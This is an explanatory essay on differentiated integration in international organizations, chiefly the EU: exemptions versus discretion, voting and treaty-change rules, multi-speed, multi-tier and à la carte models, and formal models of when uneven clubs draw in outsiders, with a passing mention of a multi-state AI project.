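# Differentiated integration and variable geometry in international cooperation

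## What differentiated integration is and how the EU takes decisions

Under differentiated integration, an organization's rules bind some members and not others, or bind them to different degrees. States mostly resort to it where every member must agree before the organization can act, because the member that wants least then sets the limit for everyone. Suppose nine of the ten countries in a climate pact would cut emissions by 40 per cent and the tenth would accept no more than 10 per cent. If the pact needs all ten signatures and a single target, the target will be 10 per cent, and the nine will accept it because it is better than nothing.

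Political scientists call this pattern the "Law of the Least Ambitious Program", a name that comes from the Norwegian scholar Arild Underdal. In *Club-in-the-Club*, the economists Berglöf, Burkart and colleagues modeled an organization whose members differ in productivity and each contribute effort to a common good. Under unanimity, the least efficient member imposes its preferred effort on all the others. The pattern is a tendency more than a law, and Hovi and Sprinz argued in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* that it covers fewer situations than the literature often assumes. In the climate example, the limit applies only as long as all ten countries must accept the same target, so one way out is to drop that requirement.

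An organization in this position can settle for an agreement that requires little, go ahead without the reluctant member, or keep everyone inside and let members take on different levels of commitment. The third option is called differentiated integration. The founders of a joint AI project, in which several states would build or control advanced AI systems together, would face the same choice. Possible members differ widely in the computing power and expertise they could bring, in how far the others would trust them with sensitive technology, and in how much outside control they would accept over their own laboratories. A single set of terms might be very weak, or might attract very few of them.

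Most of what researchers know about the subject comes from the European Union (EU), whose 27 member states make common law for some 450 million people. Only some of them share a currency, and only some have abolished border checks with one another. Uneven commitment is often the norm in international relations, according to *What is differentiated integration?*, part of a manual from the InDivEU research project at the European University Institute in Florence. States join a treaty only by their own consent, and many attach reservations when they do. The EU stands out because its law is uniform by default, so any exception has to appear in a legal text, where scholars can find and count it. Politicians often call any such arrangement "variable geometry", though in its stricter use the term means a lasting division between a more integrated group and the rest.

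### Exemption, local discretion and non-compliance

*Different yet the same?* (Princen, Schimmelfennig and colleagues, 2022) defines differentiated integration as an arrangement in which an EU-level legal norm does not apply to all member states, or does not apply to them equally. In practice, an arrangement counts as differentiated if one can name the states concerned. For example, Denmark and Ireland have exemptions from EU legislation on justice and home affairs (roughly police, courts, asylum and borders) that no other member can claim.

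A single rule that leaves room for local choice can resemble differentiated integration, but it fails this test. Many EU laws are directives, which fix a result and leave each state to choose the form and methods. The Working Time Directive gives workers at least four weeks of paid leave a year, and any member may grant more. All members have the same freedom, and differences appear only if some of them use it. The directive also allows any member to let workers agree to exceed the 48-hour limit on the working week. Because this option is open to every member, it counts as discretion under the definition of Princen and colleagues, although people commonly call it an opt-out.

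Discretion of this sort affected about 26 per cent of all provisions in new directives between 2006 and 2015, according to InDivEU's *Flexible integration*. Princen and colleagues compared discretion and exemptions across directives from the same ten years and found that the two tend to occur together rather than substitute for each other. When they read a selection of these directives closely, they found that exemptions typically dealt with one or two outliers, while discretion addressed worries that many members shared. They found only mixed support for their further guess that exemptions settle disagreements of principle and discretion settles practical difficulties.

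Non-compliance differs from an exemption because a state that ignores a rule is still legally bound by it. The European Commission, which enforces EU law, opened 13,367 infringement procedures against member states between 1978 and 2017, an average of 334 a year, and InDivEU regards these as a small part of all non-compliance. Other members can plan around an exemption, which they know about in advance, but not around a state's quiet failure to apply a rule it has promised to follow. Recent analyses do not support the suggestion, often made by scholars, that exemptions reduce non-compliance.

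Two related practices also fall outside the definition. In the first, members keep a uniform rule and compensate those it hurts, for instance with a rebate on their budget contributions or the right to host an EU agency. This works when the rule brings large overall benefits and money or prestige can satisfy the losers, but it does little for a government that objects to the rule on principle. In the second, non-members adopt parts of EU law, as Norway and Iceland do with much of single market law. Scholars call this external differentiation and usually study it separately.

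### Two levels of law and five institutions

EU law has two levels. Primary law consists of the treaties among the member states, chiefly the Treaty on European Union and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which set out what the EU may do and how it decides. Secondary law is the legislation that the EU's institutions adopt on the basis of those treaties, including directives and regulations. Regulations apply without national legislation. According to the European e-Justice Portal's *EU law*, EU law differs from most international agreements because people can rely on it directly before national courts ("direct effect") and it prevails over conflicting national law ("supremacy"). A government that dislikes an EU rule therefore finds it harder to leave the rule unenforced than it would with an ordinary convention, and has more reason to fight for an exemption beforehand.

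The European Commission, with one commissioner from each country, proposes legislation, manages the budget and checks that member states apply the law. The Council of the European Union, usually called "the Council", brings together national ministers, and the European Parliament has 720 members whom citizens elect directly. In most cases a proposal becomes law when both the Council and the Parliament adopt it. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets EU law and rules on whether member states and EU institutions have followed it. In the European Council, the heads of state or government set the EU's political direction. It does not legislate, but treaty changes pass through it. The similarly named Council of Europe, a human-rights organization in Strasbourg, is not part of the EU, as the European Parliament's *What do the EU institutions do?* points out.

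Exceptions can be made in either primary or secondary law. An exemption in primary law can take a member out of an entire policy, and it carries over automatically into legislation the EU later adopts in that field. An exemption in secondary law is usually narrower, perhaps covering a single provision of one directive, and must be compatible with the treaties. Some members have also bypassed both levels by signing a side treaty among themselves, outside the EU's legal framework. The border-free Schengen area began that way in 1985. According to InDivEU, a side treaty is easier to negotiate because only willing members need to sign, but its parties must still respect EU law and do without the advantages of EU legislation, such as direct effect and the use of the EU's budget and institutions.

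### Majority votes, vetoes and treaty change

A reluctant member's power depends on the voting rule. The Council adopts about 80 per cent of EU legislation by qualified majority, under which no single member can block a law. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, a proposal from the Commission passes if at least 55 per cent of the member states (15 of 27) vote for it and those states hold at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Thirteen states can therefore block a law, as can four or more that together hold more than 35 per cent of the population. Without the four-state minimum, Germany, France and Italy could block any law by themselves.

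The Council of the EU must decide unanimously on matters that its members consider sensitive. According to the Council's *How does the Council vote?*, these include foreign and security policy, the admission of new members, the EU's long-term budget and sources of revenue, the harmonization of indirect taxes, and certain measures in justice, home affairs and social protection. Any member can veto such a decision, but an abstention does not block it.

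Changing the treaties is harder still. Under Article 48 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, a government, the Parliament or the Commission may propose an amendment, and the European Council decides by simple majority whether to examine it. Normally a convention of national and European politicians then agrees on a recommendation by consensus, and a conference of governments settles the text "by common accord". The amendment takes effect only once every member has ratified it under its own constitution, which may require a parliamentary vote or a referendum. If four fifths of the members have ratified it after two years and others have had difficulty doing so, the matter returns to the European Council, but Article 48 gives the Council no power to bring the amendment into force without the remaining ratifications.

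A passerelle (footbridge) clause provides a shorter path for moving a policy from unanimity to qualified majority. According to EUR-Lex's *Revision of EU treaties*, the European Council must agree unanimously, the European Parliament must consent, and any single national parliament can block the change. The clause cannot be used for defence or decisions with military implications.

In September 2026 eleven EU members, including Germany, France and Spain, pushed to explore qualified-majority voting in foreign policy, Euronews' *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* (2026) reported. Their letter to Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, also recommended more use of "constructive abstention", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*. A member that formally abstains in this way need not apply the decision but accepts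 that it commits the EU as a whole, so constructive abstention is itself a small case of differentiated integration. Euractiv's *Les Allemands proposent un plan à l'UE pour contourner les vetos nationaux* reported that the German campaign irritates small countries that see unanimity as a potential safeguard, though Luxembourg, also a small country, signed the letter.

The veto largely explains why the EU has differentiated integration. In *Overcoming Crisis in the European Union*, Schimmelfennig traced the demand for it to consensus decisions among members that differ in what they want or in what they are able to carry out. If all members wanted the same thing and could manage it equally well, one rule would do, and if a majority could decide everything, it would outvote the rest. He writes that without differentiation the EU would have no common currency, no free-travel zone and no integrated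 justice and home affairs policies. That claim can't be tested, and compensation might have persuaded some of the holdouts. Still, where a policy needed a treaty change that every member had to ratify, one firm refusal was enough to block a uniform version.

Vetoes do not fully explain exemptions, because exemptions also appear in legislation that the Council adopts by qualified majority, where the majority could have overridden the objecting state but chose to accommodate it. By 2014 EU leaders openly accepted the practice. In June that year they stated that the treaty's commitment to an "ever closer Union" "allows for different paths of integration for different countries" (quoted in Jacques Delors Institute, 2015). With this political declaration they changed no treaty, but they interpreted "ever closer Union" as compatible with lasting differences.

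### Core state powers, opt-outs and exclusions

Governments' requests for exemptions cluster around core state powers, the functions most closely tied to sovereignty: money, taxation, borders, police and defence. Genschel and Jachtenfuchs (2015), in *More integration, less federation*, derived the idea of core state powers from the history of European states, which grew by taking control of armed force, of coinage, taxes and debt, and of the administration that carries out the law. As central governments gathered these powers, their territory became more unified. In the EU the same powers have had the reverse effect, because common policies on money or policing have come with national opt-outs.

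Part of the reason is that the EU can do little by itself. It has no army, and its institutions and agencies employ around 60,000 people (European Union, *Set-up and location*), while the French Finance Ministry alone employs some 140,000. When the EU moves into taxation or policing, it therefore acts mostly by regulating how national governments use their own powers, and those governments feel the constraint directly. Opt-outs can also help governments in domestic politics. As Princen and colleagues observe, an opt-out is more visible than a discretion clause deep in a directive, and a government can show it to voters who worry about sovereignty or national identity.

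Genschel and Jachtenfuchs describe opt-outs as virtually absent from market policy, while InDivEU finds that exemptions are also common in the single market and research policy. Much of the disagreement probably arises because they count different things. Countries rarely stay out of a whole policy outside core state powers, but small exemptions from particular rules occur in many fields, especially when new countries join and need time to adjust.

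For any given policy, the members of an organization that take part are the insiders, and those that do not are the outsiders. A member can be an outsider through an opt-out or through exclusion. An opt-out is a negotiated legal right not to take part. Denmark, for example, obtained one from the euro and has kept its own currency. Exclusion means that the other members keep a country out, usually until it meets set conditions. Romania joined the EU in 2007 and wanted to enter the Schengen area, but the insiders did not lift checks at its land borders until January 2025.

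Opt-outs and exclusions tend to have different motives. An opt-out usually comes from a government, often a rich and capable one, that does not want to hand over a particular power. Exclusion tends to come from insiders who doubt whether a poorer or less well-administered state can keep its budget in order or guard a common border, and who would bear some of the consequences if it failed. Temporary exemptions for new members can have either motive, since sometimes the newcomer asks for more time and sometimes the older members want protection from its competition. You cannot tell from a list of outsiders which states opted out and which were excluded. Denmark has the right to stay outside the euro for as long as it likes, while the other EU members without the euro are legally required to adopt it once they meet the conditions.

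## Multi-speed, variable geometry and à la carte integration

Politicians coined most of the names for differentiated integration while arguing about what Europe should become, and scholars later tried to sort them out. Exceptions existed before that argument began, and *The Evolution of EU Differentiated Integration between Crises and Dilemmas* (Brunazzo, 2019) notes mild and transitional ones in at least six of the ten annexes to the 1957 Treaty of Rome. In the 1970s, politicians began to propose uneven integration as a general method.

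### Three proposals, 1975 to 1994

In December 1974 the nine governments of the European Community, the EU's predecessor, asked the Belgian prime minister, Leo Tindemans, to work out what a "European Union" should be. Inflation and unemployment were high, and the nine could not agree on how to achieve the common economic and monetary policy they had promised. *Report on European Union* (Tindemans, 1975) concluded that no programme was credible if every state had to reach every stage at the same time. States able to progress had "a duty to forge ahead". Others could wait, but only for reasons that the Council, on a proposal from the Commission, accepted as valid. The states that waited would get help to catch up and would take part in assessing the results.

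He applied the idea to the "Snake", an arrangement in which some of the nine kept their exchange rates close together. He wanted Community institutions to run it, with the rest of the nine present at its discussions. All nine would remain committed to the same final objective, but on different timetables. He wrote that this "does not mean Europe à la carte". He was using the phrase as a warning four years before its best-known advocate took it up.

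That advocate was Ralf Dahrendorf, a sociologist and former European commissioner who then directed the London School of Economics. His Florence lecture, *A Third Europe?* (1979), proposed a short list of political decisions that all members would take together. Beyond that list, states would make common policies where their interests coincided and put no pressure on those that could not join at the time. Dahrendorf wanted this arrangement to become the rule. He mocked the belief that "Europe has to hurt in order to be good" in a passage that Open Europe's *Stop me if you think you've heard this* (2013) reprinted.

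Dahrendorf's version was milder than the later use of the term. He expected that à la carte action would usually lead to common policies eventually, and he pointed to the European Monetary System, an optional exchange-rate scheme that had started that March. He thought its success was already attracting the member states that had stayed out. Three former office-holders who reported to the European Council in the same year were more cautious. According to Brunazzo, they rejected a permanent two-tier system and would accept differentiated solutions only where there was no practical alternative.

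In September 1994 Germany's governing Christian Democrats revived the debate with a paper usually named after Wolfgang Schäuble and Karl Lamers, two of its authors. *Überlegungen zur europäischen Politik* (CDU/CSU-Bundestagsfraktion, 1994) warned that institutions built for six members would soon have to serve an expected sixteen. It proposed a firm core of five or six countries, including Germany, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The core countries would take part in every policy, and no other member could veto their further integration. Any member that was willing and able could join them. The paper treated "variable geometry" and "multiple speeds" as two names for one method and proposed writing that method into the treaty, partly because cooperation outside the treaty might encourage a "Europe à la carte".

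The Christian Democrats presented this flexibility as temporary, while the British government wanted it to be permanent, as The Independent's *Bonn maps out flexible routes for EU reform* reported at the time. Six days after the paper appeared, the British prime minister, John Major, welcomed its emphasis on flexibility but objected to a union "in which some would be more equal than others". The plan promised that every member could catch up, but until they did, the same countries would lead in every policy, so supporters could call it multi-speed and critics could see two classes of member.

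### Time, space and matter

By then the terms had multiplied to the point of confusion. Leruth and Lord (2015), in *Differentiated integration in the European Union*, recall that Helen Wallace and Adam Ridley had listed 11 varieties in 1985, and that by 1996 Alexander Stubb claimed to have found 30. Stubb called the result "semantic indigestion", a phrase that *A beginner's guide to differentiated integration in the EU* (2013) repeated. In *Flexible integration and the Amsterdam Treaty*, Stubb, who had worked on EU treaty negotiations for the Finnish foreign ministry, argued that flexibility was hard to negotiate in 1996 and 1997 because it meant different things to different people.

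Stubb's 1996 classification sorts the labels by time, space and matter. Integration differs in time when states do the same things at different dates, in space when a more integrated group is separate from the rest, and in matter when states choose among policies. In his later thesis, Stubb matched each main label to a legal tool. Multi-speed integration uses transitional clauses, which give a state more time. Variable geometry uses enabling clauses, which let a group go ahead within the EU's institutions. À la carte integration uses abstention from individual decisions or exemptions that a treaty spells out in advance, such as the British, Irish and Danish protocols.

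Holzinger and Schimmelfennig, in *Differentiated Integration in the European Union*, found a flaw in Stubb's scheme. Every case of differentiation involves both space, because some countries are absent, and matter, because they are absent from some particular policy. In their view, Stubb's second and third classes really differ in whether membership is fixed or flexible. With that correction, three questions are enough to define each kind: whether all members share the goal, whether the difference is temporary, and whether the same states stay out of everything.

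| Kind | Common goal? | Temporary? | Who stays out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-speed | Yes | Yes | States that are not ready yet, in one policy or several |
| Variable geometry (multi-tier) | No | No | The same states in most or all policies |
| À la carte (multi-menu) | Only for a small set of policies | No | Different states in different policies |

The names in brackets come from more recent scholarship, which speaks of multi-speed, multi-tier and multi-menu integration. They are easier to use because "tier" and "menu" indicate who stays out, whereas "variable geometry" has no settled meaning. The University of Oslo's *What is differentiated integration and what is differentiation?* groups variable geometry with core Europe as a permanent difference in status, but Holzinger and Schimmelfennig use the term for arrangements whose membership changes from policy to policy. Politicians also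 use "speed" loosely. According to the Jacques Delors Institute, the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, spoke out in 2015 against a "two-speed Eurozone" in which a powerful core would impose austerity on the others, an arrangement that counts as multi-tier under the three questions.

Three questions leave out some things that matter to anyone designing an organization. Holzinger and Schimmelfennig therefore compared ten models along six dimensions:

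- whether the differences are temporary or permanent;
- whether the units are territories or single-purpose bodies;
- whether only states differ, or regions as well;
- whether the arrangement stays inside the EU treaties;
- whether all members decide or only the participants;
- whether non-members can join.

The extra dimensions separate proposals that look alike. Holzinger and Schimmelfennig use variable geometry in a looser sense, which resembles à la carte integration because states join policy by policy. But variable geometry rests on the EU treaties, and all members take part in decisions, although non-participants are supposed to abstain. Under à la carte integration, the participants set up each scheme outside the treaties and decide alone, so full membership of the EU as a whole no longer exists. Holzinger and Schimmelfennig found real examples of nine of the ten models. The exception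 is a proposal by the economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger for single-purpose governments that could levy taxes, overlap geographically and compete for members.

Economists who design such schemes often rely on Mancur Olson's principle of "fiscal equivalence", under which a public good is provided efficiently when the same people use it, pay for it and decide on it. If a river runs through three countries, those three should clean it up. These economists do not start from uniform rules as the ideal. In their view, uneven membership can match the group to the problem better, and can be justified even when there is no deadlock.

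### Instrumental and constitutional differentiation

Speeds, tiers and menus describe who takes part in what. Differentiation can also be classified by why some states stay out. It is instrumental when a state, typically a poorer newcomer, cannot yet apply a rule or would place a heavy burden on others by joining at once. This kind should end once the state has adapted. Differentiation is constitutional when a state could apply the rule but refuses to give up a power it considers part of its sovereignty. Economic growth does not remove that objection, so constitutional differentiation tends to last.

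Brunazzo notes that instrumental differentiation usually comes with enlargement and stays within EU legislation. EU law has recognized it since at least the Single European Act of 1986, which launched the single market programme. Leruth and Lord quote the Act's instruction that the Commission consider how much effort the market would demand of less developed economies. Any exemptions had to be temporary and disturb the market as little as possible. Constitutional differentiation more often appears when a new treaty extends the EU's powers.

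Lack of capacity is not always the real reason for a temporary arrangement. Christina Schneider studied the EU's enlargement rounds and the policies that redistribute most among members: agriculture, regional funds and the free movement of workers. According to Holzinger and Schimmelfennig, she found that conflict over gains and losses drove both older members' demands for transitional arrangements and the eventual agreements. Candidates with no good alternative to membership had to accept because older members could credibly threaten to veto their entry. A newcomer cannot end such an arrangement sooner by improving its administration.

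### Three cases that strain the labels

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which set out the path to the euro, contains a legal counterpart of this distinction. Members that must eventually adopt the euro have an "objective" derogation, while Denmark and the United Kingdom received a "subjective" one. Sweden's derogation is objective in law, but Sweden has acted as if it had an opt-out. According to Bruegel (2018), a Brussels think tank, it stays out by not fulfilling one requirement. Under the legal text, Sweden is a case of multi-speed integration, with a shared goal and a temporary delay. Its conduct, however, looks like a lasting refusal to join one policy, which would be à la carte and constitutional differentiation. Sweden's conduct is surely the better guide to when it will adopt the euro.

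Romania's long wait to enter the Schengen area shows the opposite problem. The goal was common and the exclusion was officially temporary, so the three questions point to multi-speed integration. But every existing member had to agree to Romania's entry, so a single government could prolong the wait for its own reasons. Tindemans had planned for states that needed permission to lag behind, but not for a state that felt ready and was held back by others. Calling an exclusion temporary therefore requires knowing who can end it, as well as what conditions the excluded state must meet.

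Non-members fit the scheme least well. Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and Liechtenstein belong to the Schengen area without belonging to the EU, while Ireland, an EU member, has a permanent exemption. Norway can't be classed as a slow member moving toward a common goal or as part of the EU's outer tier, because it never joined. Leruth and Lord point out a drawback of such external differentiation, which is that Norway takes part in the single market without full rights to decide on its rules. A non-member may thus apply more of a policy than some members do, with less say over it.

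### The same absences arranged as tiers and as menus

Suppose an organization has ten states, A to J, and four common policies. In both versions below, three states stay out of each policy, which makes twelve absences in total.

| Policy | Absent under tiers | Absent under menus |
|---|---|---|
| Borders | H, I, J | A, B, C |
| Policing | H, I, J | D, E, F |
| Currency | H, I, J | G, H, I |
| Defence | H, I, J | A, D, J |

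The two organizations are equally uneven by a simple count of absences, but the absences are distributed differently. Under tiers, seven states take part in every policy and three in none, so 24 of the 45 possible pairs of states have no policy in common. Under menus, no state takes part in every policy, but none misses more than two, and every pair works together in at least one.

Tiers make the policies easy to run, but the outer states are hard to keep content. The seven can trade across policies, so a state that loses on currency can gain on defence from the same six partners. Because they are never outsiders, they have little reason of their own to protect outsiders' interests, and H, I and J bear the consequences every time. Social Europe's *Europe's soft-core future of differentiated integration* similarly warns that a hard core in the EU might deepen the rift with the rest, and questions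 why countries that lead on the currency should be able to lead on migration or security.

Under à la carte integration, the difficulty shifts to the links between policies. Only G, H, I and J take part in both borders and policing. D, E and F open their borders without joining the common police system, which is a problem if open borders depend on shared policing. Bargains across policies are harder because the partners change from one policy to the next, and the organization needs four lists of who votes and who pays. Brunazzo reports that Denmark raised both worries about a multi-speed Europe in 1996, saying that policies were often interconnected and that members might divide into first, second and third class.

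Menus have the offsetting advantage that each state is an outsider somewhere, so each has a reason to want outsiders treated fairly. An interviewee in Verfassungsblog's *The traditional one-size-fits-all approach to European integration is obsolete* argues that, among economies as different as Europe's, Dahrendorf's model is more flexible than two speeds and hence more robust. The example supports that argument in one respect. If H, I and J left the tiered organization, none of its four policies would lose a participant, so the three could gain little by threatening to leave. Under menus, at least two policies would lose a participant if any state left.

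## Why and when uneven commitment holds together

An uneven arrangement can last for decades or collapse. Outsiders may benefit from the insiders' work without contributing, until the insiders lose interest. Or the insiders' cooperation may hurt the outsiders, who then try to join or obstruct it. Economists and political scientists have built small formal models to work out which of these will happen. The models are useful because their explicit assumptions let readers see where they differ from real organizations.

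### Breadth against depth

Suppose five states are negotiating how much each will contribute to a common project. The most they will accept is 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units respectively. If all five must contribute the same amount and any of them can refuse, each will contribute 2, for a total of 10. Leaving out the less willing states raises the common level:

| Members | Contribution of each | Total |
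|---|---|---|
| The most willing state alone | 10 | 10 |
| The two most willing | 8 | 16 |
| The three most willing | 6 | 18 |
| The four most willing | 4 | 16 |
| All five | 2 | 10 |

Under a uniform rule, each additional member lowers what all the others contribute, which is the trade-off between breadth and depth. The total contribution is highest with three members. If each state may instead commit to its own maximum, all five can take part and the total is 30.

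Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traced the trade-off between broad membership and deep cooperation to the requirement that all members adopt an identical policy. He was responding to Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), who had argued that large organizations tend to become deeper if they start out small. Gilligan illustrated their reasoning with eleven states, ranked by how much they want to pollute a shared body of water. The members vote on a single limit, and the median member decides. If all eleven join, the limit is the one the sixth state prefers. If only the five that want to pollute least join, the third state decides, and the limit is much stricter. This reasoning favors starting with the committed states and admitting the others one by one as they become willing to accept strict limits, though states face no limit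 until they join.

In Gilligan's own model, each state would like to pollute at some level z and have every other state pollute nothing. If it actually pollutes x, its utility is −(x − z)² − Σy², where the sum runs over the other states' pollution levels y. One state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each state it invites. If any of them refuses, there is no treaty in that round, and bargaining continues with a proposer picked at random. If a member later cheats, the others return to their old pollution levels for a set number of periods.

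He works through a case in which four states would each pollute 1 unit if left alone and a fifth would pollute 2, for a total of 6. If all five sign, the proposer, one of the four cleaner states, gets a limit of about 0.51, the other three get 0.11 each and the fifth state gets 1.34, for a total of about 2.18. If the four cleaner states exclude the fifth, the total is about 3.47, partly because the fifth state still pollutes 2 units and partly because the four cut less themselves, polluting 1.47 units between them instead of 0.84. The fifth state's cut makes the treaty worth more to everyone, so when it joins, the proposer can ask more of the other members before they would refuse.

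This helps to explain why the founders of some large organizations never argued about breadth and depth. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade treaty, began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60 per cent of the market economies then, and its core members kept nobody out for being too protectionist. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals came into force in 1989 with members that accounted for 82 per cent of world consumption of the main chemicals, and it did not hold them all to the same level. A currency union, by contrast, has one money supply, and when EU members planned theirs, they argued about a "hard core" and set entry conditions that kept some states waiting.

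Gilligan's result depends on the rule that one refusal stops the treaty. In his example, the fifth state would be better off outside, enjoying cleaner water while the other four made the cuts. It signs only because there would otherwise be no treaty. Real treaties usually take effect without every relevant state, a limitation Gilligan acknowledges. He also modeled a benefit that members cannot withhold from non-members. The GATT fits his conclusion better than it fits his model, because GATT members could withhold low tariffs from non-members.

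Setting a separate level for each state also has drawbacks. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* (Thompson and Verdier) points out that offering every state the same agreement wastes incentives on states that could comply easily, while tailoring agreements to each state multiplies the work of negotiating them. The total of 30 also assumes that the first state will still contribute 10 when it sees the fifth contribute 2, which may not hold in market regulation. *Grand theories, differentiated integration* (Schimmelfennig and Winzen, 2019) observes that firms in countries with strict rules want similar rules elsewhere, so that foreign competitors do not gain an advantage. Those firms therefore value an agreement largely for its uniformity.

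Whether the trade-off appears may also depend on the stage of cooperation and on how depth is defined. Large groups of states differ most when they first negotiate a trade deal together. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off is present at that stage but expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. Depth has several dimensions, including how specific the obligations are, so Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, consider a simple choice between depth and participation probably misleading. In the model of climate agreements in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, narrow agreements are deep and long-lived, while broad ones are shallow and short-lived.

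### Who joins later

Gilligan's fifth state wants to stay out because the water gets cleaner whether or not it signs. Economists call such a benefit or cost to non-participants an externality. A benefit is excludable if participants can withhold it from non-participants, as they can with low tariffs but not with clean water.

Kölliker (2001), in *Bringing Together Or Driving Apart the Union?*, built a theory of differentiated integration on this distinction, asking whether closer cooperation among willing EU members would eventually draw in the unwilling ones. The pull is strongest for excludable network goods, such as passport-free travel, which insiders can keep to themselves and which become more valuable as more states take part. It is weakest for common pool resources, which outsiders can use freely and which each user depletes for the others. Taxes on mobile companies are an example,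 because if a group of countries agrees to keep its rates up, a country outside can keep its own rate low and attract their firms. Four other types of good fall between these extremes.

A simple formula, which is an illustration and not Kölliker's own, shows what the outsider is weighing. Suppose a policy has n insiders, and each participant produces a benefit b for every insider, itself included. Joining costs a state c. If it stays out, it still receives a share s of the benefit that the existing insiders enjoy. It will join if

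b(n + 1) − c > s·b·n

Suppose b is 2, c is 10 and n is 6. The state gets 2 × 7 − 10 = 4 if it joins and 12s if it stays out, where s is the share of the benefit that leaks to outsiders. It therefore joins only if s is below one third. If half the benefit leaks, the state stays out because it gets 6 as an outsider and only 4 as a member.

The formula also shows why clubs can grow quickly once they reach a certain size. Suppose none of the benefit leaks and three outsiders face joining costs of 13, 15 and 17. With six insiders, joining is worth 14, so only the state with a cost of 13 joins. Its entry raises the value of joining to 16, so the second state joins, which raises the value to 18, and the third follows. If half the benefit leaked, the six insiders could attract only states with costs below 8, so none of the three would join. If all of it leaked, the club's size would make no difference,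 and a state would join only if b exceeded c.

Outsiders can also lose from the insiders' cooperation, in which case s is negative. For example, a common market may draw investment away from neighbouring states. If s is −0.25, the outsider loses 3 by staying out. A state with a joining cost of 16 would then join, because losing 2 is better than losing 3, although it would prefer that the club did not exist. A state with a cost of 20 would stay out and lose 3, as would a state that the insiders refused to admit. Both have good reason to obstruct the club if the wider organization gives them a vote on it.

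The formula assumes that the insiders are willing to admit any state, that every participant is equally useful, and that the benefit does not shrink as more states share it. It leaves out bargaining, in which the insiders could pay a reluctant state to join or set stricter terms for entry. It also leaves out voters who object to a policy on principle.

Schengen is the standard example of how integration among some states can draw in others. According to Holzinger and Schimmelfennig, Thomas Gehring found in 1998 that the border-free area changed outsiders' choices in three ways. Their only options were now to accept the insiders' rules or give up passport-free travel. The insiders' stricter external border controls left them worse off, and they could not enjoy open borders without joining. Outsiders whose preferences were fairly close to the Schengen rules therefore had an incentive to join.

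Kölliker found that the euro, Schengen and the Dublin Convention on asylum, which all had strong features of excludable network goods, had succeeded, while tax harmonization had proved extraordinarily difficult. In a later book, Kölliker widened the comparison to 15 cases in five policy areas, from roughly 1985 to 2000, and also tested whether excludability makes willing states readier to go ahead in the first place. The cases generally supported both predictions.

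Kölliker's theory assumes that governments respond to the material benefits of a policy, and it leaves out ideology and domestic politics, which help explain the exceptions to it. The euro is an excludable network good, yet it failed to draw in the countries with opt-outs, which Holzinger and Schimmelfennig attribute to referendums that governments had lost or expected to lose. Britain eventually joined an agreement on social policy that it had rejected at Maastricht, but because its government's ideology had shifted, not because the policy had become more attractive. This omission is a serious gap for core state powers, where ideological and domestic political objections are common.

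A more recent challenge comes from Anghel and Jones (2025), who argue in *From club to commons* that the EU may have begun by producing benefits that only members could enjoy, but soon became a system of common pool resources, which it cannot easily deny to outsiders. Their examples include the single currency, which Kölliker counted among the excludable goods. If they are right, exclusion is a weaker incentive than it was in the 1990s. By contrast, *International Unions* presents a formal model in which each country finds integration more worthwhile when others integrate too. On that assumption, optional schemes such as the euro and Schengen can exist alongside deeper integration. The disagreement is partly about which benefits to consider, since countries outside a common currency can still benefit from the financial stability it depends on.

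### Inner clubs as a threat

The threat of forming an inner club can be enough to make a reluctant state contribute more. In the model by Berglöf and colleagues, the least efficient member limits what the organization can achieve, but the stronger members can overcome this limit by threatening to form an "inner organization" without that member. If the weak member would lose more from being left behind than from working harder, it agrees to work harder, and the inner organization never forms. A list of existing inner clubs therefore cannot show how often the threat has worked.

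The threat also depends on the assumptions that cooperation produces externalities and that the organization's charter is incomplete. *Widening and deepening* (2008), by the same four economists, assumes that all members benefit equally but that effort is more burdensome for some. It also makes the strong assumption of a "Leontief" production function, in which the lowest contribution limits the result. In the example of the five states, the extra effort of the others still counted, so the total was 30 even though one state contributed only 2. A weak member has less power to hold the others back in such cases. Berglöf and colleagues also find that majority rules prevent inner organizations from emerging.

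The insiders must also be able to carry out the threat, so threatening to form an inner club is most useful while the rules still allow one. In the asylum dispute of 2015 and 2016, some governments wanted reluctant Schengen members to accept a share of asylum seekers. Schimmelfennig argues that a threat to expel the reluctant states might have worked if Schengen had still been a separate treaty outside EU law, since the others could have refounded it without them. But Schengen had become part of EU law, and refounding it would have required a treaty change that the reluctant states could veto.

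Participation rules can also put pressure on a state that would rather stay out. Bård Harstad's *Flexible integration?* (2006) examines mandatory and minimum participation. Under a minimum rule, an agreement takes effect only if a set number of states sign. In the earlier formula, a state that received half the benefit without contributing preferred to stay out, because it got 6 instead of 4. If the agreement needed seven members to take effect, the state would get 0 by refusing and 4 by joining, so it would join.

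But the other six would each get 12 − 10 = 2 without the seventh, so they would be tempted to drop the minimum and go ahead. A state that expects this will hold out. Mandatory participation removes the temptation, but it also forces in states that would lose from the policy on balance, and under unanimity those states will veto it. Flexible participation therefore makes most sense where members differ greatly and little of the benefit leaks to those that stay out. The case for requiring everyone to take part is stronger where members are similar and most of the benefit leaks.

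### New policies and policies in crisis

Whether members want differentiated integration depends on how much they differ. Whether they can have it depends on what Schimmelfennig calls supply conditions.

Whether uneven commitment holds together depends partly on the size of the willing group. A handful of states may be too few to share costs efficiently, and a group that spans several regions is less easily accused of discrimination. However, a larger group is not always better. InDivEU's *When and how to use differentiated integration?* distinguishes two kinds of policy. In some, such as the single market or police cooperation, every extra member adds to the benefits, so differentiated integration is second best, for use when a uniform rule is politically impossible. In others, such as fishing and monetary policy, only certain combinations of countries gain, and differentiated integration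 can be the best solution available.

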